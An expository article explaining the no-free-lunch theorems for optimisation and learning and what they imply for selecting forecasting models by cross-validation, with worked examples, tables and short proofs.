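# No-free-lunch theorems and the limits of cross-validation in choosing a forecasting model

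## Forecasting models, past data and the question of which will win

People who need forecasts usually have several models to choose from. A hospital predicting next month's admissions, or a grid operator predicting tomorrow's demand, can run each model on past data, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep the model with the best score. When the models are scored on data held out from the fitting, this is called cross-validation. It works with almost any model, and its users hope that the model that did best on past data will also do best in the next period. The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s, give a reason to doubt this. They show that no method of learning from data, including cross-validation, beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

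*Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasting models on COVID-19 counts in Ontario. The candidates are machine-learning models and ARIMA models, a classical family that predicts a series from its own recent values and recent errors, and both kinds have settings to choose. The study evaluates the candidates in twelve rounds. Each round fits them to the weeks up to a cutoff date and scores them on the following twelve weeks, and the next round uses a later cutoff. The usual rule, given in *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, is to choose the model with the lowest average error across the rounds. Forecasters then use that model to predict future weeks.

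### Series, forecasters and losses

A series is a list of values in time order, $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$. The data-generating process is the mechanism, random or not, that produces those values. For the Ontario counts, it includes the virus, the people who catch it, the laboratories that test them and the clerks who enter the results.

A forecaster, or forecasting model, is a rule that predicts later values of a series from its past values, $\hat y_{t+1} = f(y_1, \dots, y_t)$. The rule includes the procedure for fitting its parameters. Giacomini and White (2003) insist on this in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, because a good model can produce bad forecasts when its parameters are poorly estimated. Fitting the same equation to five years of data and to fifty therefore gives two forecasters, and either may predict better.

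The stretch of past data on which a model is fitted is its training span. The future stretch over which the forecasters compete is the forecast window. (The forecasting literature calls the length of that window the horizon, and the last known data point the forecast origin.)

The loss is the number that scores a forecast against the outcome, and lower is better. Common choices are the absolute error $|y - \hat y|$ and the squared error $(y-\hat y)^2$. Changing the loss can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. The Ontario researchers tuned their models on squared relative error, $\left((y-\hat y)/y\right)^2$, so a miss of 10 cases produces a loss 100 times as large in a week with 10 cases as in a week with 100.

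### Independent draws, stationary processes and drift

How much past data help predict the forecast window depends on the process. Rolls of one die are independent, meaning that no roll influences another, and every roll has the same probabilities. Past rolls therefore help only in estimating those probabilities. Someone who already knows them can't predict the next roll any better by seeing the latest one.

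The temperature inside a refrigerator rises and falls as the compressor cycles, so this minute's reading is a good guide to the next one, and the readings are far from independent. But if the refrigerator is working properly, the pattern is the same this week as last week. A process like this is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on the date. Formally, the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values stays the same when the run is shifted in time (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*).

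If the door seal wears out over a year, or somebody turns the dial, the process itself changes, slowly in the first case and suddenly in the second. Both changes are drift. Economic series drift for mundane reasons as well as dramatic ones. Giacomini and White mention statistical agencies that redefine a variable or lose part of their budget, new trade laws, and new technology used by buyers and sellers.

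Seasonal data, such as ice-cream sales that peak every July, are not stationary, because the probabilities in July differ from those in January. But the yearly pattern may still be stable, and a forecasting model that takes the calendar into account can use it.

### How cross-validation scores a model

A model's score on its own training data flatters the model. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace that observation back to the early 1930s. The remedy is to split the data, fit on one part and score on the other. With $B$ different splits, where split $j$ has a training set $T_j$ and a held-out set $V_j$, the cross-validation score of a forecaster $A$ is

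$$\widehat{L}(A)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|V_j|}\sum_{i\in V_j}\ell\big(y_i,\hat y_i^{(j)}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y_i^{(j)}$ is the prediction that $A$ makes for $y_i$ after fitting on $T_j$. The selected forecaster is the one with the smallest $\widehat L(A)$. The procedures in common use differ only in how they draw the splits. With twelve months of data, four of them look like this:

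| Procedure | Fits on | Scores on |
|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | months 1–9 | months 10–12 |
| k-fold (k = 4) | nine months picked at random | the other three; four rounds, so that every month gets one score |
| Blocked k-fold (k = 4) | everything outside one block of three neighbouring months | that block; four rounds |
| Rolling-origin | months 1–3, then 1–6, then 1–9 | months 4–6, then 7–9, then 10–12 |

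A single hold-out is quick, but the result depends on one stretch of time. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level during that period can let a poor model beat a more suitable one.

Random k-fold makes fuller use of the data, but it suits independent draws and can give misleading scores on a time series. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) points out that the weather at noon is much like the weather at one o'clock, so if a random split holds out one of those hours and trains on the other, the model is tested on nearly the same conditions it trained on, and its score comes out too good. A random split also lets a model train on March and May and then predict April, which is filling a gap rather than forecasting.

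Blocked k-fold keeps neighbouring observations in the same fold, which leaves far fewer held-out values with a near-duplicate in the training set. Some versions also discard a few observations on either side of the held-out block. However, the model still trains on data from after that block. When months 4–6 are held out, it trains on months 7–12 as well as 1–3.

Only rolling-origin validation (and the single hold-out, which is one round of it) always predicts later values from earlier ones. Its early rounds, however, have little data to fit on. The training span can grow from round to round, as in the table, or keep a fixed length and drop its oldest values, which makes sense if old data are no longer relevant. The held-out stretch should be as long as the forecast window. Svetunkov illustrates this with 25 observations and three-step forecasts. The first round fits on observations 1–15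 and scores 16–18, the next fits on 1–16 and scores 17–19, and the eighth and last round scores 23–25.

People with thousands of related series can also fit a model on the history of some series and score it on the later values of others, as Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) do in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*. The procedure that gives the most accurate estimates depends on the series. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, found that different procedures were most accurate for stationary and changing series.

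### A worked example

A bakery sells 20, 22, 18, 24, 26 and 28 loaves on six consecutive days, and the baker wants a forecast for day seven. One model predicts the last value, and the other predicts the mean of all values so far. The loss is the absolute error, and the first training span covers three days.

| Training span | Next value | Last-value forecast | Its loss | Mean forecast | Its loss |
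|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Days 1–4 | 26 | 24 | 2 | 21 | 5 |
| Days 1–5 | 28 | 26 | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Average | | | 3.3 | | 5.0 |

The last-value rule has the lower average loss, so cross-validation selects it, though a baker who had stopped after the first round would have chosen the mean. For day seven, the last-value rule predicts 28 loaves and the mean predicts 23. The last-value rule does better if the bakery sells 26 or more; otherwise the mean does. The recent climb makes 26 or more look likely only if the baker assumes that sales will keep rising or at least hold steady, an assumption that the six numbers do not contain.

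### The repeat and switch forecasters

A series with only two values is simpler still. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a daily bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not, and treat a learning algorithm as a function from the record of past days to a guess about today. Any daily yes/no question will do, such as whether it rained. Write $y_t = 1$ for yes and $y_t = 0$ for no, and consider two forecasters:

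- "repeat" predicts yesterday's value, $\hat y_t = y_{t-1}$;
- "switch" predicts its opposite, $\hat y_t = 1 - y_{t-1}$.

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Scoring starts on day two, the first day with a previous outcome to use. "Repeat" is the yes/no version of the naïve or persistence forecast, which predicts the last known value again. Hewamalage and colleagues call this arguably the simplest benchmark in forecasting. It is a serious benchmark because, in theory, no forecast does better on a random walk, a series in which each step is a fresh random draw with mean zero.

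Exactly one of the two rules is right each day. Neither has any parameters to fit, so validating them only requires counting their errors. The average loss of "repeat" is the share of scored days on which the answer changed from the day before, and the average loss of "switch" is the remaining share.

### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Whether past data can guarantee a winner depends largely on what "guarantee" means. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, a forecaster that always predicts heads has an expected loss of 0.4 per toss, and a rival that always predicts tails has an expected loss of 0.6. A guarantee of lower expected loss, as in this example, is a claim about an average over all the outcomes the process might produce.

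For a series with memory there is more than one such average. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, distinguish the loss expected given the history that actually occurred,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_{T+1},\hat y_{T+1}) \mid y_1,\dots,y_T\big],$$

from the same loss averaged over all the histories that might have occurred. Anyone about to make a forecast cares about the loss given the actual history. Giacomini and White argue the same for comparisons between forecasters: a test of which one is more accurate on average need not reveal which one will be more accurate next, given what is known today. Cross-validation does not aim squarely at either target. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that it estimates the average error of models fitted on other training sets from the same population,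 and not the error of the fitted model at hand.

It is also possible to guarantee lower loss with high probability. Over 101 tosses, the heads forecaster makes fewer mistakes than its rival with a probability of about 98%, but over three tosses the figure is only 65%. Much of learning theory consists of statements that hold with a given probability, although many of them bound the expected loss rather than the loss on the next few outcomes. *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (Yuan, 2025), for example, derives an upper limit on a forecaster's expected loss from the losses observed so far. In simulations with 3,000 to 10,000 observations, the limit held in more than 95% of the samples. For model selection, the typical result in the survey by Arlot and Celisse is that the selected model does almost as well as the best candidate, either in expectation or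 with large probability. They add that nobody can expect to pick the best candidate with certainty, because which one is best depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

A model can also win by having a lower average loss in the long run. The heads forecaster's average loss settles at 0.4 and the other's at 0.6, so from some toss onward the heads forecaster stays ahead. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) relates a forecaster's risk to a long-run average of this kind, for processes that are stationary and ergodic (roughly, a single long run displays everything the process typically does). A forecaster with a lower long-run average can still do badly on any finite number of days.

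A forecaster that is better on average can still be worse in a single case, as an example from baseball shows. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compared the win probabilities published by the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds, over 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019. Vegas was better on average over most of that period. In the forecasts they print for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, Vegas also had a slightly lower average squared error, 0.295 against 0.302. Yet FiveThirtyEight was closer to the outcome in four of the seven games, including the deciding one, so choosing Vegas for its long record would have meant choosing the worse forecast for game seven.

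The question about the next period involves a stricter condition than any of these, which is lower loss in one specified window. Cerqueira and colleagues write $A_{sel}$ for the model with the lowest cross-validation score and $A^{*}$ for the model that turns out to have the lowest loss on the later data. Guaranteeing that $A_{sel} = A^{*}$ for this window requires assumptions that rule out every continuation of the series in which another candidate wins. The baker would have to rule out sales of 25 loaves or fewer. With "repeat" and "switch" and a window of one day, one would have to know already whether tomorrow's answer will match today's, which is enough to work out tomorrow's answer without either forecaster.

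## The no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation

Most forecasting models contain numbers that somebody has to choose before the model can predict. A baker who forecasts sales by averaging the last few days has to decide how many days to average, and an ARIMA model needs a coefficient for each past value it uses. The usual way to choose is to try various numbers and keep the ones with the lowest loss. This is a search problem, and *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

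### Candidates, objective functions and algorithms

The search space $X$ is a finite set of candidates, such as the numbers of days the baker might average. An objective function $f$ gives each candidate a value, here a loss, from a finite set $Y$. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ different objective functions, because each of the $|X|$ candidates can have any of the $|Y|$ values. Requiring both sets to be finite is a minor restriction in practice, since a digital computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits.

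A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next candidate to evaluate, given the candidates evaluated so far and their values. The theorem covers algorithms that meet two conditions:

- The algorithm receives only the values. It has no access to the formula for $f$ or to its slope.
- It never evaluates the same candidate twice.

The performance measure can be any function of the sequence of values obtained, such as the lowest of the first $m$ values, but it cannot include computing time.

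Simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms, two popular general-purpose methods, fit this description if repeated evaluations are not counted. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, does not, because it uses the slope of the loss.

### The theorem and a proof by counting

Write $d_m^y$ for the sequence of values that an algorithm obtains in its first $m$ evaluations. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$ and any such sequence,

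$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all objective functions. If the algorithms involve no randomness, each probability is 0 or 1, so each side simply counts the functions on which the algorithm obtains that sequence.

Wolpert and Macready proved this by induction, and Köppen, Wolpert and Macready (2001), in *Remarks on a recent paper on the "no free lunch" theorems*, gave a simpler version. For algorithms without randomness, counting is enough:

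1. Fix an algorithm and a sequence $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The first candidate $x_1$ is the same for every function, because the algorithm has no values to react to yet. The sequence starts correctly only if $f(x_1)=y_1$.
2. The pair $(x_1, y_1)$ determines the second candidate $x_2$, and the sequence continues correctly only if $f(x_2)=y_2$. The same holds at every later step.
3. After $m$ steps, these conditions have fixed $f$ at $m$ different candidates and left it free at the other $|X|-m$. Exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions satisfy them.

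That number does not depend on the algorithm, so every algorithm obtains every sequence equally often, and any score computed from the sequence has the same average for every algorithm. A randomised algorithm is equivalent to choosing a deterministic one at random, so the result holds for it too.

This means that no algorithm beats picking candidates at random. It also means that a hill-climbing algorithm, which always moves towards higher values, is as good at finding a minimum as one that always moves down.

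### Three candidates and eight functions

Suppose the baker considers averaging over one, two or three days, and records a 0 for each option if its held-out loss is acceptable and a 1 if it is not. There are $2^3=8$ possible objective functions. In the one labelled 101, for example, only the two-day average has an acceptable loss.

A fixed-order algorithm tries one day and then two days, whatever the first result is. An adaptive algorithm also starts with one day. If the result is 0, it tries two days next, but if the result is 1, it skips to three, as a person might if they expected a setting next to a bad one to be bad too. Each algorithm gets two evaluations.

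| Function | Fixed order: values | Lowest | Adaptive: values | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/4 | | 1/4 |

Both algorithms obtain each of the four possible pairs of values on exactly two functions, in line with the formula $2^{3-2}=2$. Their results differ only on 101, where the fixed order does better, and 110, where the adaptive algorithm does better. The gain from skipping ahead on 110 therefore equals the loss on 101.

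### Performance as a match between algorithm and prior

The average in the table gives all eight functions equal weight. A baker with some experience would not do that. Let $P(f)$ be the prior over problems, that is, the probability that $f$ is the objective function at hand. The probability that algorithm $a$ reaches a performance $\phi$ after $m$ evaluations is then

$$P(\phi \mid a, m)=\sum_f P(\phi \mid f, a, m)\,P(f \mid a,m)=\sum_f P(\phi \mid f, a, m)\,P(f).$$

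The first step splits the probability up by function. The second uses the fact that the choice of algorithm does not affect which problem turns up. The result is an inner product, in which two lists with one entry per function are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the algorithm affects only the first list and the world affects only the second.

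If $\phi$ is "found a 0 within two evaluations" and the functions are in the order of the table, the first list is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) for the fixed order and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0) for the adaptive algorithm. Both contain six 1s, so under a uniform prior of 1/8 per function, each algorithm succeeds with probability 3/4. Under any other prior, the adaptive algorithm is better if $P(110)>P(101)$ and worse if $P(110)<P(101)$.

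The theorem still matters for real priors, which are never uniform, because knowing that a prior is not uniform doesn't tell the baker which algorithm to use. Two priors that are both far from uniform can favour opposite algorithms. Suppose that the first setting is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each further setting has the same result as its neighbour with probability 0.8. Then 110 has probability 0.08 and 101 has probability 0.02, and the adaptive algorithm is better, with an average lowest value of 0.34 against 0.40 for the fixed order. If neighbouring settings agree with probability 0.2 instead, 110 still has probability 0.08 but 101 has probability 0.32, and the fixed order is better, with an average of 0.10 against 0.34.

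The two algorithms also tie under some non-uniform priors. For example, they tie if each setting is bad with probability 0.1, independently of the others, because 110 and 101 are then equally likely.

Wolpert turns this into a second theorem by averaging over priors instead of functions. Let $\pi$ be a prior and $\Omega$ the set of all priors. For any two algorithms,

$$\int_\Omega \mathbb{E}_\pi(\Phi \mid m, a_1)\,d\pi=\int_\Omega \mathbb{E}_\pi(\Phi \mid m, a_2)\,d\pi,$$

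where $\Phi$ is the performance. The proof is short. By symmetry, a function's probability averaged over all priors is the same for every function, so averaging over priors gives the same answer as averaging over functions with equal weights. In the baker's case, every prior has a mirror image in which 110 and 101 trade probabilities, and whatever one algorithm gains under the first it loses under the second. This is still an average with equal weights, now on priors, and someone with reason to think some priors more plausible than others need not accept it.

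Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Wolpert and Macready argue that structure in a problem justifies an algorithm only if the user knows the structure and chooses the algorithm to reflect it. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, replies that common general-purpose algorithms may already suit the problems people care about, so that one general assumption is enough and users don't need a new one for each problem. Both sides accept the mathematics, and both need an assumption. For the baker, it would be that neighbouring settings tend to give similar losses. This is easy to believe, but it is a claim about bakeries and averages and does not follow from the theorem.

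The theorem implies only that an algorithm that does better on a set of tests does worse on average over the remaining functions, when all of them count equally. Most of those functions may never come up. Strauss and Balasubramanian therefore make too strong a claim in *No Free Lunch* when they write that whoever shows an algorithm to be better on a set of tests is actually proving that it is worse.

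### Sets of functions on which all algorithms tie

The algorithms can also tie on fewer than all eight functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, with equal weights, all algorithms tie on a set of functions under every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any of its functions' values among the candidates always produces a function in the set. The set {011, 101, 110} is closed because it contains every arrangement of one 0 and two 1s. On this set, the lowest value found averages 1/3 for both of the baker's algorithms.

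On closed sets the common performance can be worked out exactly. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of evaluations needed to find an optimum when $n$ of the candidates are optimal:

$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 settings of which 10 are optimal, every algorithm needs 91 evaluations on average.

They also prove that, under a non-uniform prior, all algorithms tie if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. The baker's independent settings meet this condition, but the priors with agreeing or disagreeing neighbours do not.

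Few sets are closed. The eight functions fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain, and a closed set has to include each group entirely or not at all. That leaves $2^4-1=15$ closed sets out of $2^8-1=255$ non-empty ones. The general count, which Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, derive in the same way, is

$$2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}}-1.$$

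With eight candidates and two values, the closed fraction is already about $10^{-74}$.

The tiny probability that a set is closed is weaker evidence than it looks, because it assumes the set is drawn at random, and nobody chooses problems that way. As McDermott recounts, Whitley and Watson objected that any particular set of problems is extremely improbable by this standard, including the set that people want to solve.

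Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on steepness. Suppose the baker's losses range from 2 to 10 loaves, but losses at neighbouring settings always differ by less than 8. Some shuffle of these losses would put the 2 next to the 10, producing a function outside the set. The set is therefore not closed under shuffling, and the same reasoning applies whenever neighbouring candidates cannot differ by the full range of values. Limits on the number of local minima (candidates better than all their neighbours) have the same effect.

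But a set that is not closed may still offer little to gain. Igel and Toussaint call such a gain a possible "free appetizer". Suppose the baker knows that longer averages are never better than shorter ones, which leaves 000, 001, 011 and 111. This set is not closed, but both algorithms in the table still have an average lowest value of 1/4. An algorithm that tries three days and then two does worse, at 1/2. So the knowledge helps the baker avoid this third algorithm, but not choose between the original two.

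A general preference for simple functions has a similarly uncertain benefit. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) studies a prior that gives more weight to functions that short computer programs can generate. For example, all functions with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere are shuffles of one another, but a short program can place the 1 at the first candidate, while most positions in a large search space take more bits to specify. The functions therefore have different probabilities, and some algorithms do better than others under at least one performance measure. This advantage need not be large, according to the paper.

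### Exceptions to the theorem

The simplest exception is an algorithm that evaluates the same candidate more than once. If the baker evaluates the same day twice, the average lowest value is 1/2 instead of 1/4. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows more generally that revisiting candidates breaks the closure condition. This is a reason to keep a record of past evaluations, but it does not help in choosing between two algorithms that both keep one.

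Algorithms that perform equally well on average can also have lopsided results on individual functions. Wolpert and Macready give an example with three candidates, A, B and C, and three possible values, 1, 2 and 3. The first algorithm starts at A, then goes to B after a 1 or a 2 and to C after a 3. The second starts at B, then goes to A after a 1 and to C after a 2 (where it goes after a 3 makes no difference). If A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, the first algorithm obtains 1 and 2, and the second obtains 2 and 3. There is no function on which the first obtains 2 and 3 and the second obtains 1 and 2.

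Now suppose the pair {1, 2} has a loss of 0, the pair {2, 3} has a loss of 2, and anything else has a loss of 1. The first algorithm wins by two points on one function and never loses by two, but it loses by one point on two more functions than it wins by one. Someone who mainly fears large defeats would have a reason to prefer it without knowing anything about the problem. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved that there are no such asymmetries between algorithms whose evaluated candidates never overlap, but they did not know how common the asymmetries are in general. Wolpert has since speculated that such asymmetries might eventually justify preferring cross-validation to its opposite.

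Algorithms can differ in average performance when the performance measure depends on values that the search has not observed. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready show this for self-play, in which a program trains against itself and then enters one move in a contest. Their example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1, which makes 16 possible payoff tables. A move is worth its lowest payoff, because the opponent will find the most damaging reply.

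Suppose training has tested one reply to each move, with payoffs of 1/2 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. Move 1 is certain to be worth 1/2. Move 2 is worth 1/2 or 1, depending on the untested reply, and its worth averages 3/4 over the payoff tables that fit the data. A program that enters move 2 therefore beats one that enters move 1 on average over those tables, weighted equally. Weighting payoff tables equally gives a non-uniform distribution of worths, because taking the minimum makes low worths more common. Service and Tauritz present a further case in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*.

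For continuous search spaces, such as all numbers between 0 and 1, whether the theorem holds depends on which functions are allowed. Auger and Teytaud, in *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms*, concluded that it generally fails. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, found that it holds if the function's values at all points are independent draws from one distribution, or if the function is constant. The first case involves functions so irregular that they are not measurable, which roughly means that their averages over an interval cannot be computed. When Alabert and colleagues require measurability and finite variance, the theorem holds only for essentially constant functions.

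Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, objects that measurability is an artificial requirement. Shuffling the points of an interval arbitrarily can turn a measurable function into a non-measurable one, so the requirement rules out closure under permutation. Vose is right that the exception comes from this requirement. Still, hardly anyone fitting a forecasting model expects its loss to be a non-measurable function of its parameters, and the search space on a computer is finite.

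### Objective functions that change during the search

A baker who tests one setting this week and another next week may find that the losses have changed in between. Wolpert and Macready's second theorem covers this case. The search starts with some function $f_1$, and before each later evaluation a rule turns the current function into another one. The rule may differ from step to step, but it must always be one-to-one, so that no two functions turn into the same one. Otherwise the changes could turn all functions into ones that suit some algorithms better than others.

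For any fixed $f_1$, all algorithms have the same average performance over all such rules. With the baker's eight functions, there are $8!=40{,}320$ one-to-one rules for a single step, and $7!=5{,}040$ of them turn $f_1$ into any given function. All eight functions are therefore equally likely after the first change, and the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever setting the baker tries. The score excludes the first evaluation because $f_1$ has not changed yet and some algorithms start at a better candidate than others. The theorem holds whether the score uses the values the algorithm obtained or the values the same candidates have at the end.

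The tie disappears if the pattern of change is known. Wolpert and Macready consider functions whose values all shift by one candidate at every step. An algorithm that moves with the shift gets the same value every time. If the baker's three settings form a ring and $f_1$ can be any of the eight functions, this algorithm's average lowest value after two steps is 1/2, while one that moves the other way achieves 1/4. Knowing that a process drifts therefore helps in choosing between algorithms only if we also know something about how it drifts, which can be as useful as knowing that the process is stable.

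### Search in forecasting, and its limits

Forecasters search when they fit parameters and when they choose settings such as the length of an average or the number of past values in an ARIMA model. In the search for settings, $X$ is the list of options and $f(x)$ is the cross-validation score of option $x$. According to the theorem, no tuning method finds low scores faster than random trials on every conceivable table of scores. Actual tables are probably much smoother than most conceivable ones, because a nine-day average and a ten-day average make similar forecasts and so have similar scores.

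Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper also considers how to choose between algorithms by their past results. When two algorithms have each searched the same function for a while, a user who wants to continue with one of them could follow a sensible rule and pick the one that has found the lower value, or follow a perverse rule and pick the other. Wolpert and Macready prove that, for any fixed function, the two rules do equally well when averaged over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced the results so far. An algorithm here is a list of which candidate to try after each possible record, and the entries used so far do not constrain the later ones. Most such lists follow no consistent idea, so the average is weak evidence about two well-designed algorithms. Still, the result shows that a user cannot justify continuing with the current leader by assumptions about the problem alone, and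 must also assume something about the algorithms.

The baker can evaluate all three settings, after which every algorithm has found the same lowest held-out loss. But the setting with that loss may not have the lowest loss next week, which depends on sales that have not happened yet. The theorem for optimisation covers only performance measured on values already obtained, and the self-play example shows that ties can disappear when performance depends on values nobody has observed. Forecasting therefore needs a separate theorem about error on cases outside the training data.

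## The no-free-lunch theorem for learning and prediction

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether the daily bowl of oatmeal will be tasty on each of three days, seeing each result before making the next prediction. There are $2^3=8$ possible sequences of results, few enough to list. A forecaster needs a guess for each of seven possible records of past results (one empty, two of one day and four of two days), so there are $2^7=128$ possible forecasters.

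Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that all 128 methods have the same spread of errors. Each is right every day in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one. The table shows this for "repeat" and "switch", with 1 for tasty and 0 for not. Both need a guess for day one, and here both guess 1.

| History | Error of "repeat" | Error of "switch" |
|---|---|---|
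| 111 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 110 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 101 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 011 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 010 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 001 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 000 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This holds for any rule because the pattern of right and wrong guesses, for example "right, wrong, right", determines the history. The guess for day one is fixed, so knowing whether it was right reveals the first outcome. That outcome determines the guess for day two, and so on. Over three days there are eight patterns and eight histories, so each pattern belongs to exactly one history. Over $T$ days, the number of histories with exactly $e$ errors is $\binom{T}{e}$ for every forecaster, whether it is a large neural network or a rule that ignores the data. With equal weight on all histories, the average error rate is 1/2, the same as for guessing at random.

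The same result holds for forecasters who give probabilities. Suppose a forecast of 70% has an error of 0.3 when the oatmeal is tasty and 0.7 when it isn't. A cautious forecaster then has fewer very good and very bad histories, but the average error over all histories is still 1/2.

### Error on unseen cases

Schaffer (1994) and Wolpert (1996) proved this for classification, where the task is to label cases by their features. Schaffer called the result a conservation law for generalisation performance. Suppose a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and that these three features determine whether it is tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl and $2^8=256$ ways to label them as tasty or not. After a learner has seen the labels of six kinds, four labellings of the other two are still possible. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of these labellings, one right in two,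 and neither right in one.

The theorem concerns the off-training-set error, which is the average loss on cases that did not occur in the training data. If cases from the training data also count, learners no longer all have the same average error. A learner that memorises the six labels and guesses the other two has an average error of 1/8 over all eight kinds, while one that ignores the data has an average error of 1/2. Memorising helps when old cases recur, but in a time series every forecast is for a new date, after a longer record than any before it, so it always concerns an unseen case.

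The general theorem also allows for noise. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a bowl of kind $x$ is tasty, and draw each $p(x)$ separately from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For any learner $A$ and any size of training set $S$ that leaves some kinds unseen,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[L_{\text{off}}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12,$$

where $L_{\text{off}}$ is the off-training-set error. The training data carry no information about $p(x)$ for an unseen kind. Its average is 1/2, so either guess is wrong half the time. The distribution does not have to be uniform. For example, each $p(x)$ could be 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, because the average would still be 1/2.

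The tie depends on the loss, which so far has been 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose the baker sells 20, 24 or 28 loaves, all equally likely whatever happened before. A forecaster that always predicts 24 has an average squared error of about 10.7, while one that always predicts 28 has an average of about 26.7, so they don't tie. A tie requires every prediction to have the same set of losses across the possible outcomes, which is true when the loss counts errors but not when it is squared error. Even under squared error, though, no forecaster can use past sales to do better than always predicting 24.

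### A version without averaging

In their 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a different theorem, that every learner fails on some problem that another learner solves. In the precise version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give, if the training sample is at most half as large as the number of possible cases, there is a problem on which the learner's expected error, here measured over both seen and unseen cases, is at least 1/4, while another learner's is zero.

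The proof takes a few lines:

1. Take $2n$ equally likely cases and a training sample of $n$. At least half of the cases remain unseen.
2. Averaged over all labellings, the learner's error on the unseen cases is 1/2, so its overall error averages at least $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$.
3. An average of at least 1/4 requires at least one labelling on which the error is at least 1/4.
4. A learner that outputs exactly this labelling, whatever the data, has no errors on it.

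The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, so the theorem doesn't require all labellings to be equally likely. In return, the theorem is weaker and doesn't imply that all learners are equally good. The learner that succeeds does so only because it happens to contain the right answer.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument about series in 1963. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to reduce inductive reasoning to a formal logic. Such a method should eventually pick up any pattern that a computer program can generate. It should also be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam proved that no method can do both. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof:

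1. Take any computable forecaster that gives a probability for the next value of a yes/no series.
2. Each day, run the forecaster on the record so far, and let the next value be one to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less.
3. These instructions are themselves a program, so the resulting series is computable. The forecaster never settles on the right values, but another forecaster that runs this program predicts every value correctly.

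If the forecaster is "repeat" and its first guess is 1, the series is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. "Switch" predicts this series perfectly if its first guess is 0. A forecaster that predicts the more common value so far, and 1 in a tie, fails on the same series. More sophisticated forecasters fail on more complicated series. If the loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability given to what happened, the forecaster loses at least one bit per day, or 365 bits in a year, while its rival loses nothing.

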